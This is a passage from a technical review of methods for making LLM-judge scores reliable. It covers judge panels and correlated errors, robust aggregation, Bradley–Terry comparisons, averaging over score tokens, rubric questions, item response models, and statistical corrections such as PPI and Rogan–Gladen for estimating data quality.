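| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% |

Comparing the panel with its best judge understates the panel's usefulness, because finding the best judge requires the correct answers. On MNLI, the nine judges averaged 67.5%, so a team that picked one at random would on average have scored 4.5 points lower than the panel. A panel helps when a team doesn't know which judge to trust, but a team with enough labelled examples may do better by finding the best judge and using it alone.

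Using judges from different companies helped little. Errors from two models of the same family had a correlation of about 0.44 on MNLI, compared with 0.39 for models of different families, and the three most similar pairs were all from different companies. Asking the judges to reason before answering made their errors more alike, and the nine judges were then equivalent to only 1.94 independent votes.

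Some of the shared errors may not be real mistakes, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. If all nine models side with a large minority of readers, each is counted as wrong. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.67 votes.

These were also not alignment scores. When judges score alignment, they could share more errors because they learned similar ideas about safety, or fewer because their developers have different policies. The formula doesn't predict whether a panel will beat its best member. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labels for online shops, 21 combinations of model and prompt were worth only about 2.6 votes, yet the panel beat each one. Equal votes probably work best when the judges are about equally good, since several weaker judges can outvote a much better one.

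### Keep the best judges or all of them?

Those results suggest dropping weak judges, but Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, recommends keeping them. Li used panels of 38 to 174 judges, many of them reward models, on four sets of paired answers. Li wanted a calibrated probability that one answer is better, meaning that predictions made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Li used half the labelled pairs to learn how much to trust each judge and to adjust the combined probabilities, then tested the result on the other half.

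The measure was log loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability given to the correct answer, so lower is better. On RewardBench 2, the full panel had a log loss of 0.006 and the five most accurate judges had 0.013. Across the four datasets, the full panel beat the top three, five or ten judges in 11 of 12 comparisons.

In theory, adding a judge can't make the best possible prediction worse if the team knows how each judge behaves, because the team can give the new judge's vote no weight. A judge that is wrong 70% of the time is as useful as one that is right 70% of the time, because the team can reverse its verdicts. Without calibration, though, adding weak judges lowered accuracy. On JudgeBench, the three most accurate judges combined were right 80.3% of the time, while all 38 combined were right 73.9% of the time.

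But the low losses are hard to reconcile with those accuracies. After calibration, even a simple majority vote had a log loss of 0.023 on JudgeBench. A pair adds at least 0.69 to the sum of the losses if the correct answer gets a probability below 50%, so the calibrated vote can have been wrong on at most about 3% of pairs. Before calibration, it was wrong on about 30%, and rescaling its probabilities should hardly change that. One possible explanation is that the correct answer nearly always had the same label, which would have let the calibration step predict it without using the judges. Unless someone rules this out, the experiment is weak evidence for keeping weak judges.

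Calibration also needs labelled examples, about 30 or more in these tests, and for alignment the labels depend on whose ratings a team uses.

### One failing judge

Most panels average their scores, which works badly when one judge fails completely. If two judges give a document a 4 for safety and the software records a 0 because it can't read the third judge's reply, the average is 2.7, while the median is still 4.

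With several criteria, a team could take the median score for each one separately. *ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) instead treats each judge's set of scores as a point and uses the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the judges' points. This can catch a judge whose scores each look plausible but make an unlikely combination.

Suppose the correct scores on two criteria are 2.5 and 2.5. Two competent judges give (2, 2) and (3, 3), and a failing judge gives (0, 5).

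| Method | Combined scores | Distance from the correct scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average | 1.67, 3.33 | 1.18 |
| Median of each criterion | 2, 3 | 0.71 |
| Geometric median | 2.21, 2.79 | 0.41 |

Acharya and colleagues tested the method by corrupting the scores of real judges. When they replaced 30% of the scores in a panel of three small models with random combinations of the lowest and highest values, the geometric median had a typical error of 1.18 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with about 1.45 for the average. On uncorrupted scores, the geometric median was at most 6.4% worse than the average, and usually less than 1% worse.

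A corruption rate of 30% is far higher than most teams will see. Unreadable replies were 0.6% of all replies on one benchmark and 3.4% on another, although the smallest judge's rate on the second was 33%. A team can also detect an unreadable reply and ask again. The geometric median is more useful against failures that look like valid scores, such as a judge that gives everything the maximum. It doesn't help when two of three judges fail in the same way, and the average is slightly better for ordinary random error.

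### Judges that fail together

When several judges tend to make the same mistakes, a better method would give their agreement less weight than agreement among independent judges. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, do this with the Ising model, which comes from physics and describes how neighbouring magnets influence each other. It uses one number for each judge's tendency to vote yes and another for each pair's tendency to vote together. If two judges nearly always agree, whatever the document, the second adds little evidence.

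A more flexible version lets these pairwise numbers depend on the correct answer. If judges agree closely on toxic comments but disagree more on harmless ones, close agreement is evidence that a comment is toxic. The software estimates all of this from the votes, without human labels.

Ten judges, including three Claude models and two DeepSeek models, voted on three tasks. The table shows how often each method reached the correct answer.

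| Task | Majority vote | Weighted vote | Model with fixed dependence | Model with dependence that varies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whether a passage answers a question | 80.4% | 82.0% | 89.9% | 91.2% |
| Whether a comment is toxic | 69.5% | 69.4% | 78.0% | 79.2% |
| Whether a summary is accurate | 56.1% | 73.7% | 80.6% | 80.1% |

These gains seem to conflict with Kohli's conclusion that how votes are combined hardly matters. Kohli's two stable alternatives to a majority vote closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges, but both ignored the correlations between judges. A third method used the correlations and closed 20.6% of the gap on RewardBench, but it did worse than a majority vote on AlphaNLI. Kohli argues that no weighting can make a panel worth about two independent votes worth three, but the formula for effective votes describes a simple average,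 so it doesn't limit a method that learns from the pattern of agreement.

The main results compare the dependence models only with other ways of voting, so they don't show whether a panel would beat its best judge. The models also need a lot of data. Ten judges form 45 pairs, and the more flexible version needs two numbers for each pair, which the researchers estimated using 1,000 to 3,000 items. A project that scores a whole training collection would have enough data. But the method handles only yes-or-no votes, so a project with a 0 to 5 scale would first have to convert its scores, for example by asking whether each is 4 or above. The method also can't detect a mistake that all the judges share if their votes follow the same pattern as when they are right.

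### Splitting a fixed budget

If the scores will train a small rater, the best use of a fixed number of calls is to score as many documents as possible once each. The rater already averages over similar documents. Scoring a new document reduces both the effect of the judge's random error and the error from having too few examples, while scoring the same document again reduces only the effect of random error. A team could also assign each document to one of several judges at random. The rater would then learn roughly the average of the judges' scores, at no extra cost if the judges charge the same.

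When comparing the average scores of two chatbots, adding questions helps only up to a point, because a judge may consistently favour one chatbot's style. Anand estimated this effect from 350,000 judgments of 42 systems. With the standard MT-Bench prompt, reaching a reliability of 0.75 took 77 questions with one judge but only 30 questions, or 60 calls, with two. With one judge, no number of questions was enough to reach 0.80. The same problem would arise in comparing two collections of documents if the judge consistently preferred the style of one.

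When each document's own score matters, some documents need more calls than others. Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, give every document a few calls, estimate how much its scores vary, and send the remaining calls where the average is least certain, so each document's number of calls is roughly proportional to the variance of its scores. They tested this on 1,000 chatbot answers, with two judges and four criteria, and the goal was to minimize the largest error on any answer. With 50,000 calls, their method did at least as well as an even split of 100,000 in four of the eight settings, and somewhat worse in the other four. But 50,000 calls is an average of 50 per answer, including 20 that every answer received at the start. Few projects could afford that many calls per document for a training collection.

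For choosing training documents, it makes more sense to concentrate calls on documents that might be selected. Suppose a team can pay for 40,000 calls and wants the best 1,000 documents from a very large collection. Suppose also that 60% of the variance in a single score comes from differences between documents that the judges agree on, 20% from disagreements between judges about particular documents, and 20% from random error. If everything is normally distributed, the average quality of the selected documents is again √reliability times the average for the share kept. That average is 1.75 standard deviations for the top 10%, 2.06 for the top 5% and 2.34 for the top 2.5%.

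| Design | Documents scored | Reliability across judges | Average quality of the 1,000 selected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One judge, four calls | 10,000 | 0.71 | 1.47 |
| Four judges, one call each | 10,000 | 0.86 | 1.62 |
| One judge, two calls | 20,000 | 0.67 | 1.68 |
| Two judges, one call each | 20,000 | 0.75 | 1.79 |
| One judge, one call | 40,000 | 0.60 | 1.81 |
| One judge, then four others on the best 5,000 | 20,000 | 0.88 after rescoring | 1.93 |

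Repeated calls to one judge are the worst use of the budget here. Scoring more documents once works better than scoring fewer documents several times, because a larger pool contains more excellent documents. The two-stage design does best. It spends 20,000 calls scoring each document once and 20,000 more on the highest-scoring quarter, then ranks that quarter by the average of all five scores. The first stage discards only about 5% of the documents that the five judges together would have selected.

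The ranking of the designs would change under other conditions. With only 10,000 documents, four judges would be the best single-stage design. If extra replies from the same judge were almost free, as they can be for long documents, repeated calls would be worth adding to any of these designs. If the other judges were much worse than the first, adding a second judge could do harm.

Errors that all the judges share would reduce every figure in the last column by the same proportion. If a fifth of the variance that the judges agree on came from clarity instead of alignment, the two-stage design would give 1.72 instead of 1.93. Splitting the 40,000 calls differently among the same judges would not recover the difference.

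## Do comparisons, probabilities or detailed rubrics give steadier scores?

Instead of asking the judge the same question several times and averaging the scores, a team can have it compare documents or answer many narrow questions. The team can also keep the original question and calculate the score from the judge's probabilities instead of using a single digit.

### Turning comparisons into scores

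A judge's severity has no effect on a comparison, because it applies to both documents. But most ways of selecting documents need a number for each one. The Bradley–Terry model, which is also used for reward models, turns comparisons into scores by setting the gap between two documents' scores equal to the log-odds that one beats the other.

Suppose a judge compares documents for clarity. A beats B in 12 of 15 comparisons (odds of 4 to 1), and B beats C in 10 of 15 (2 to 1). If we set C's score to 0, B's is ln 2, or 0.69, and A's is 0.69 + ln 4, or 2.08. The model then predicts that A would beat C with odds of 8 to 1, or 89% of the time, although the judge never compared them.

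Now suppose the judge does compare A with C, and A wins only 9 of 15. No three scores fit all the results, so the software finds the scores that make the results most probable. At those scores, each document's expected number of wins equals its actual number, which is 21 for A, 13 for B and 11 for C. The scores are 0.94 for A, 0.19 for B and 0 for C.

| Result | Observed | Fitted |
| --- | --- | --- |
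| A beats B | 80% | 68% |
| B beats C | 67% | 55% |
| A beats C | 60% | 72% |

The surprising result has moved all three documents closer together.

In *QuRating*, Wettig, Gupta and colleagues (2024) applied this method to selecting training text. They first ranked ten documents by writing style themselves. GPT-3.5 Turbo then either scored each document from 1 to 10 or compared all 45 pairs. They measured how well its rankings agreed with theirs using Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Tau was 0.79 for comparisons (about 40 pairs in the same order) and 0.61 for single scores (about 36). Comparisons were also steadier over three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.01, compared with 0.06 for single scores.

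The test was very small, and comparing documents took more model calls than scoring them. Comparing 45 pairs takes at least 45 calls, which is enough to score each document four times. Averaging those scores would probably have narrowed the gap.

Half a million documents form about 125 billion pairs, too many to compare. Wettig and colleagues compared 250,000 pairs on each of four criteria, then trained a small rater so that the gaps between its scores predicted the judge's preferences. Each document appeared in about one comparison, which can be enough because a small rater averages over similar documents. The rater matched over 93% of the judge's preferences on new pairs, and scoring 260 billion tokens took 520 GPU hours.

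Selecting text by educational value produced a model about as good as one trained for 50% longer on randomly chosen text. Selecting by writing style, the criterion in the test with ten documents, barely improved the model's performance on tasks. A judge can therefore compare texts well on a criterion that is not very useful for choosing training text.

*Edu-QuRating* (Garrod, Ince and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often A would win a comparison from the probabilities that GPT-4.1 mini gave to the tokens "A" and "B", instead of repeating the comparison. On 500 test samples, this came within 0.03 of the repeated-sampling estimate on average and took a twentieth of the calls. A rater trained on 20,000 comparisons had a loss of 0.307 on new pairs. The loss fell to 0.245 with 200,000 comparisons and 0.244 with 400,000, so the last doubling barely helped a rater of that size. A larger rater matched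 91.7% of the judge's preferences, averaged over six criteria such as factual accuracy and engagement.

Those accuracy figures measure agreement with the judge, not with people. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin, 2026) compared model verdicts with human ones on 13,952 pairs of arguments from debates. Twelve open models judged each pair three times on logical, rhetorical and dialectical quality. Their verdicts were steady, with at most 7.75% of labels differing across runs. But the best judge, Llama 70B with examples in its prompt, agreed with a human reader on only 52.9% of pairs, compared with 46.9% for always answering "A". Its Bradley–Terry scores had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the human ones.

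The agreement is weaker than the "moderate" level that Ocampo and colleagues infer from a kappa of 0.493, because random answers got 0.286 on the same calculation when they should get close to 0. However, only one person judged each pair, so some of the disagreement probably comes from errors in the human labels.

### Order effects, circular preferences and the missing zero

Two of the twelve models tended to pick the argument shown second, whatever the prompt, and their rankings had almost no relation to the human ones. With a bias this strong, an argument's score depends largely on how often it was shown second.

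The usual remedy for position bias is to ask in both orders and average the probabilities, as Wettig and colleagues did. This doubles the number of judge calls. Averaging gives equally good documents equal scores, but it also shrinks real gaps. Suppose the true gap between two documents is 1 in log-odds, and the judge adds 2 to the log-odds of whichever document comes second. The better document then wins 95% of the time when it comes second and 27% when it comes first. The average is 61%, so the learned gap is only 0.45.

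Preferences can also be circular. If document A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all at the same rate, the Bradley–Terry model gives all three the same score because they have the same number of wins. *TrustJudge* found at least one contradiction of this kind in 15.2% of sets of five answers for Llama 3.1 70B, 24.3% for GPT-4o and 54.7% for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters.

In most of these cases, A tied with B and B tied with C, but A and C didn't tie, which is not a true circle. We should expect this from any judge that misses small differences, since two differences too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one. The standard procedure also made ties more common by recording one whenever the two orders gave different verdicts.

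*TrustJudge* instead adds each outcome's probability (win, tie or loss) across both orders and picks the outcome with the highest total. The three rates fell to 4.4%, 6.0% and 17.8%. Accuracy, measured as agreement with human-checked verdicts, improved less, rising from 80.4% to 81.6% for the 70B model and from 72.1% to 78.9% for the smallest. *Who can we trust?* (2026) handles unreliable comparisons by using several judges and estimating how far to trust each one's verdicts.

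Better aggregation can't give the scores a zero point, and a zero point matters most for safety and alignment. Adding 10 to every Bradley–Terry score changes none of the predicted comparison results. Garrod and colleagues kept documents that scored above the median on factual accuracy, engagement and teaching structure, about 16% of the collection. A rule like this would keep some documents even if every document in the collection were full of errors.

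### Averaging over the score tokens

The best argument for comparisons is that they find differences that single scores miss. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 scored answers from 0 to 100 and compared 7,000 pairs directly. In 3,662 of those pairs, both answers got the same score although one was better. When GPT-5 compared the answers in these tied pairs directly, it picked a winner for 97.9% of them and was right 78.5% of the time.

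A more capable judge can produce worse scores. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) had two judges assess descriptions of a simulated spacecraft landing. The stronger judge ranked them more accurately than the weaker one but scored them less accurately, because it gave so many 0s and 9s that half the pairs tied. However, a forced choice doesn't always reflect a real difference. In Yagubyan's tests, judges that had to choose between answers with almost equal scores often gave unstable verdicts.

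If ties are the main weakness of single scores, taking the mean of the judge's score distribution, which was 3.6 for the neighbourhood document, can reduce them with less compute than comparing documents. Suppose the probabilities for scores of 2, 3 and 4 are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 for one document and 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 for another. The most probable score is 3 for both, but the means are 3.3 and 2.7, so the documents no longer tie. Taking the mean also removes the noise from sampling a single score, which has a standard deviation of 0.64 for either document.

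Wang and colleagues compared the mean with the most probable score for four judges on RewardBench and MT-Bench, counting a tie as half right. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. The table shows the RewardBench results for pointwise scores from 1 to 9 that the judges gave without reasoning.

| Judge | Accuracy, most probable score | Accuracy, mean | Pairs tied on most probable score | Accuracy of the mean on tied pairs |
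| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% | 88.0% | 17% | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.2% | 79.3% | 35% | 69% |

Breaking ties accounts for nearly all of the gain. For GPT-4o, being right on 72% of the tied pairs instead of getting half credit adds 3.7 points (0.17 × 22) of the total 4.0. For Llama, the same calculation gives 6.7 of 7.1 points.

Asking for a finer score doesn't work as well. On a scale from 1 to 99, the most probable score still tied on 20% of pairs for GPT-4o and 24% for Llama, and its accuracy fell slightly for both models. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) point out that models favour a few numbers, especially round ones on long scales. They suggest that patterns learned from training text may be one cause.

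For safety, a team may care more about the chance that a document is bad than about its average score. Wang and colleagues lowered each mean score, with a larger reduction when the probability below the mean was more spread out. This raised accuracy only from 88.0% to 88.4% for GPT-4o and from 79.3% to 79.9% for Llama.

The method works best when the judge gives its score immediately. When the judges wrote a brief explanation first, the accuracy of the mean fell to 87.4% for GPT-4o and 72.7% for Llama. After writing an explanation, a judge usually puts most of its probability on one score, so averaging adds little. These judges date from 2024 and their explanations were short, so the result doesn't show that long reasoning makes current models worse judges.

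*TrustJudge* takes the mean score on a 100-point scale, then converts it back to the original range. It tested how often scores conflicted with the same judge's comparisons, for example when the higher-scoring answer lost the comparison. For Llama 3.1 70B, the conflict rate fell from 23.3% to 14.9%. Part of that drop occurs simply because means rarely tie, and equal scores also counted as a conflict if the comparison had a winner.

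The new scores were not much more accurate than the ordinary ones. On the 5-point scale, they were closer to the human-checked score in 51.8% of cases for the 70B model, 50.3% for GPT-4o and 45.4% for the smallest Llama. A judge's scores and comparisons can agree because they contain the same systematic error.

### Do comparisons still win?

Licht and colleagues tested comparisons against means. They used five open models to measure fear of immigration in survey answers, negativity in campaign advertisements, and grandstanding in congressional hearings. Comparisons did better than plain single scores, but means usually did as well as comparisons or better. The table shows rank correlations with human judgments for the largest Qwen model, with five examples in the prompt.

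| Quality | Comparisons | Mean of single scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fear of immigration | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Negativity | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Grandstanding | 0.56 | 0.66 |

The human reference scores came from a Bradley–Terry model fitted to people's comparisons, which if anything should have favoured comparisons. This is fairly good evidence that much of the usual advantage of comparisons comes from rounding in single scores.

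Comparisons reproduced the distances between documents better than means did. On grandstanding, the Qwen model's typical error was 0.19 with comparisons and 0.29 with means, on a scale from 0 to 1. A team that only ranks documents can ignore this difference, but it could matter if the scores are used as a reward. The mean also helped little when a judge put nearly all its probability on one digit. Llama 3.3 70B did this, so its averaged scores for the advertisements were almost as bunched as its ordinary ones.

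Comparisons also require a more capable judge. In Wang and colleagues' tests without reasoning, GPT-4o's accuracy on RewardBench was 90.5% when it chose between two answers and 88.0% when it scored each alone. Llama 3.1 8B did worse when choosing, with 68.6% accuracy against 79.3% when scoring.

The mean requires nothing extra where the probabilities are available, but many commercial services return few or none. GPT-4o's interface lists only the 20 most probable tokens, and for over 90% of Licht and colleagues' texts at least one of the nine scores was missing from the list. The missing scores are very improbable, so leaving them out should hardly change the mean. Two-digit scores are harder to handle because some models split them into two tokens, which is why the scale stopped at 9.

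With a reasoning model, probabilities may be unavailable, or they may be nearly useless because they leave out the variation between lines of reasoning. To account for that variation, a team has to repeat the call and average the scores.

### Splitting a criterion into questions

A broad criterion leaves a judge to decide what counts and how much. A team can make some of those decisions in advance by asking narrow yes-or-no questions and adding up the answers. For the neighbourhood document, the questions might be whether it attributes a trait to an ethnic group, whether it uses a slur, and whether it encourages anyone to act against the group. Chen and colleagues also preferred narrow criteria for their rewards.

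A model's answers to rubric questions can be very steady. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 checked answers about software against 510 yes-or-no criteria five times and gave the same verdict all five times on 99.2% of the criteria. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a judge read ten worked solutions ten times each, and its repeated answers to the same question agreed 98.3% of the time.

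At that rate, each answer differs from the judge's usual one about 0.9% of the time. If the errors are independent, the total over 20 questions has a standard deviation of about 0.4 points, or 2% of the scale. Yagubyan's random error of 0.6 points on a scale from 1 to 10 is about 7% of that scale, but the tasks and judges differed. Questions about software or mathematics also often have a definite answer, so answers to alignment questions would probably be less steady.

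Evidence that yes-or-no questions bring scores closer to human judgments is weaker. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) found that replacing three grades with two raised the F1 score for agreement between model judges and people, averaged over the grades, by about 20 percentage points. But random guessing gets about 33% with three equally common grades and 50% with two, so much of the improvement could come from having fewer grades to confuse.

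The way scores are combined matters too. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) split a broad instruction-following rubric into parts and combined their scores with a rule that is very sensitive to disagreement on any one part. GPT-4o's tau with human judgments was 0.536 with the broad rubric and 0.167 with the split one. Under such a rule, a wrong score on one part can cancel a clear overall difference.

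Splitting up the text instead of the criterion has had mixed results. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) compared judging an answer claim by claim with judging it as a whole. Judging claim by claim was 7 to 16 percentage points less accurate on one dataset, 2 to 7 points less accurate on another, and at least as accurate on a third.

A detailed rubric also depends on its wording. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), judges and people differed in how they used top levels worded as absolutes, such as "Entirely accurate". For factuality, one judge seldom gave the top level, which people often chose. For coherence, all five judges gave the top level to several texts that people had rated one level lower. The researchers didn't test other wordings, so the wording may not be the cause of these differences.

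### Judges that agree more without being more right

If judges disagree because a rubric is vague, clearer wording should reduce the disagreement. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested this with five judges from three companies. They split rubrics into 75 parts, found the parts the judges disagreed on most, and had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite them. They used human labels only in the final check.

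Rewriting the disputed parts of the rubric raised Krippendorff's alpha between the judges from 0.577 to 0.646 on a set of news summaries. Rewriting the same number of other parts had little effect, so the gain came from choosing the disputed ones. Presenting the original rubric as a list of parts, without rewriting any, slightly lowered agreement, to 0.556.

But the judges' agreement with the human experts did not improve. Their tau with the experts' ratings changed by −0.007 (95% interval −0.037 to 0.021). On medical conversations and on dialogue, neither kind of agreement improved enough to meet the standard Han and Kim had set in advance.

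The new wording probably led the judges to agree on a wrong answer to each disputed point, so their separate errors became a shared one. The same can happen when human readers train on a detailed rubric.

The rewriting didn't reliably reduce random error either. On the summaries, scores varied less between repeated runs for the two judges from OpenAI and Google, but more for Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

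Good questions also take work to write. Physicians wrote 48,562 yes-or-no criteria for HealthBench, the source of the medical conversations, according to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026). Most of those criteria are specific to particular conversations. A project that scores web documents needs a short list that applies to nearly every document, and a short list gives many documents the same total score.

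### Restoring a common scale

Comparisons give a fine ranking with no zero point, while yes-or-no questions give a fixed standard but many ties. Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, combine them using item response theory, which exam researchers developed to put students on one scale through questions they have in common. Here the documents take the exam. The probability that document i passes question c is

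P(pass) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−γ(θ − β))

where θ is the document's quality, β is the question's difficulty and γ is how sharply the question separates good documents from bad ones. When θ equals β, the document has a 50% chance of passing.

They applied this to search results. For each search, a judge repeatedly scored groups of ten documents, and the software used only the gaps between scores to fit a Bradley–Terry model. The judge also answered five questions about each document, from an easy one (is it on the right topic?) to a hard one (does it treat the topic in depth?). The software then converts each search's Bradley–Terry scores to the common scale:

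θ = τ × (Bradley–Terry score) + α

The shift α sets the missing zero point, and the stretch τ, which is always positive, corrects the spacing. Both come from the yes-or-no answers for that search.

Suppose documents X and Y each have a Bradley–Terry score of 1, but in different searches. X's search has a stretch of 1 and a shift of 0, so its quality is 1. The documents in Y's search fail many more questions, which gives a shift of −2 and puts Y at −1. With the difficulties that Schmidt and colleagues estimated, their chances of passing are:

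| Question | Difficulty | X passes | Y passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is it on the right topic? | −2.57 | 98% | 86% |
| Does it answer the question directly? | 0.71 | 58% | 12% |
| Does it treat the topic in depth? | 4.12 | 10% | 3% |

A team could therefore set an interpretable cutoff, such as keeping documents with at least a 50% chance of passing a given question.

To test the scale, 46 people graded search results without seeing the scores. The rank correlation between a search's average score and its average human grade was 0.538 before the conversion and 0.795 after it. The conversion doesn't change the order within a search, so it can't correct a mistaken comparison. The comparisons still improved on the questions alone, because three other models rated the combined method's top ten documents above those chosen by the questions alone in 81% to 99% of searches, excluding ties.

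The human graders answered questions much like the judge's, which probably raised the correlation. Schmidt and colleagues also note that both the graders and the judge rated how relevant a document seemed, not whether it was correct. With a smaller judge and fewer calls, the method cost $3.72 per search for an average of 287 passages, or about 1.3 cents each. At that rate, a million documents would cost roughly $13,000. New documents need further judgments and a new fit.

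Using this model for alignment would be harder because it places documents on a single scale, where one that passes a hard question should usually pass the easier ones. But a text could give careful, balanced advice and still contain a slur. Schmidt and colleagues suggest separate scales for qualities such as correctness and safety. Even a good fit wouldn't show that a scale measures alignment rather than, for example, clarity.

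*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* uses the same mathematics to check a judge. It treats different versions of a prompt, such as one with a typo and one that is paraphrased, as the exam questions. The statistical model estimates how good a text must be to get each score under each version. If the required quality differs between versions, the judge is stricter under some than others.

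The methods differ in what they correct, and a team can combine several of them:

| Method | Error it reduces | Error it leaves | Extra cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comparisons in both orders, with Bradley–Terry scores | Severity, ties and preference for a position | Preference for a style; no zero point | Two calls per pair, and usually a small rater |
| Mean over score tokens | Noise from drawing a digit; ties | All systematic error in the expected score; variation between lines of reasoning | None, if the service returns probabilities |
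| Yes-or-no questions | Random error, if the questions are narrow | Whatever the questions leave out or get wrong | Writing the questions; longer replies or more calls |
| Rewriting disputed parts of a rubric | Disagreement between judges, on one of three datasets | Errors that the judges share | Test scoring by several judges |
| Item response model | Differences in zero point and spacing between groups of documents | Wrong order within a group; questions that measure the wrong quality | Comparisons and questions for every document |

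## Can the remaining error be estimated and corrected?

Most methods for correcting a judge's systematic error use a sample of human scores. A few hundred are often enough to correct the average score of a collection, but correcting the scores of individual documents is much harder.

### Correcting an average

Suppose a team wants to know how clear its documents are on average, on a scale from 1 to 5. A judge scores all of them, and the mean is 3.8. People then score 200 documents picked at random, and their scores are on average 0.4 lower than the judge's scores for the same documents. The corrected estimate is

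judge's average on all documents + average of (human score − judge's score) = 3.8 − 0.4 = 3.4

This method is called prediction-powered inference (PPI). If the differences have a standard deviation of 1 point, their average over 200 documents has a standard error of 1/√200, or about 0.07. That gives a 95% interval from 3.26 to 3.54.

The method works whatever pattern the judge's errors follow, as long as the sample is random. For example, if the judge overrates long documents, their errors get the right weight because a random sample contains long documents in about the same proportion as the collection. A sample that isn't random may give those errors too much or too little weight.

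The 200 human scores would also give an unbiased estimate on their own, so the judge is only worth using if it makes the estimate more precise. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare PPI with a tuned version called PPI++:

human average + λ × (judge's average on all documents − judge's average on the labelled ones)

Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. For a very large collection, the best λ is the slope of the line that predicts human scores from the judge's. The variance of the estimate is then 1 − r² times the variance from human scores alone, where r is the correlation between the judge's scores and the human scores. With a correlation of 0.9, 200 human scores are as good as about 1,050 without a judge. With a correlation of 0.5, typical of Sunkavalli's judges on Portuguese essays, 200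 human scores are as good as about 267.

The correction applies only to the collection as a whole, so it may not fit the part that a project selects. Documents often reach the top tenth because the judge overrated them, so their scores are probably more than 0.4 too high. To measure the quality of the selected text, a team needs human scores for a random sample of that text.

### Correcting a percentage

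For yes-or-no labels there is an older correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to judges. It uses the judge's sensitivity (the share of correct answers it accepts) and specificity (the share of wrong answers it rejects), both estimated from human labels. The judge accepts some correct answers and some wrong ones, so

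share accepted = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share of correct answers gives

true share = (share accepted + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In Lee and colleagues' example, the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. If it accepts 60% of answers, the true share of correct answers is (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) ÷ (0.9 + 0.7 − 1), or 50%. The judge's acceptance rate is too high when fewer than 75% of answers are correct and too low when more are, so it makes good and bad collections look more alike than they are.

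The denominator is J, which also determines how much signal is left in a noisy yes-or-no reward. When J is small, dividing by it magnifies any mistake in the estimated error rates. Chen and colleagues proved that PPI always has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction when the random sample of labels is large and the judge is imperfect. In their simulations, when the judge was right only 60% of the time, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++.

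Another test of the methods used Chatbot Arena votes, with three pairings of Claude Opus 4 with another chatbot and two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2. The corrections used 10% of the votes as labels. The 90% intervals for Claude's win rate were 27 to 30 percentage points wide with PPI++, 35 to 44 with ordinary PPI, and 76 to 96 with Rogan–Gladen. In three of the six combinations of judge and pairing, the intervals from uncorrected verdicts never contained the true win rate.

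But the judges seem to have added almost nothing. Each pairing had only 41 to 49 labelled votes, and the usual formula gives an interval of 23 to 26 points from those votes alone. J was between 0.14 and 0.46, so neither judge agreed with the voters closely enough to help much.

Even a fairly accurate judge helps little when the team wants to measure something rare. In the earlier filtering example, 1% of documents are harmful, and a judge that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest flags 5.85% in total. With the exact error rates, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives 1%. If the team estimates the specificity at 0.94 instead of 0.95, the formula gives a negative share. Chen and colleagues' variance formulas give these typical errors for a team with 500 random labels and a very large collection:

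| Method | Typical error, in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| Human labels alone | 0.44 |
| PPI | 0.98 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.15 |
| PPI++ | 0.42 |

The judge is more useful here for choosing which documents people read. If people label 250 documents that the judge flagged and 250 that it didn't, and the team weights each group by its share of the collection, the typical error falls to 0.24 points.

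### Reusing a correction on other documents

An advantage of the Rogan–Gladen correction over PPI is that it can still work on a collection with a different share of good documents. On a labelled collection where half the answers are correct, the judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 accepts 60%, so PPI subtracts 10 points. On a new collection where 80% are correct, the judge accepts 78%. Subtracting 10 points gives 68%, while the Rogan–Gladen formula gives the correct 80%.

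This only works if the judge's error rates are the same for both collections. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) describes a case where they differ. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered biology questions with known answers, and Mistral Large judged whether they were right. Mistral Large's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's. Measured against the known answers, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen.

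| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| PPI++, separate labels for each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

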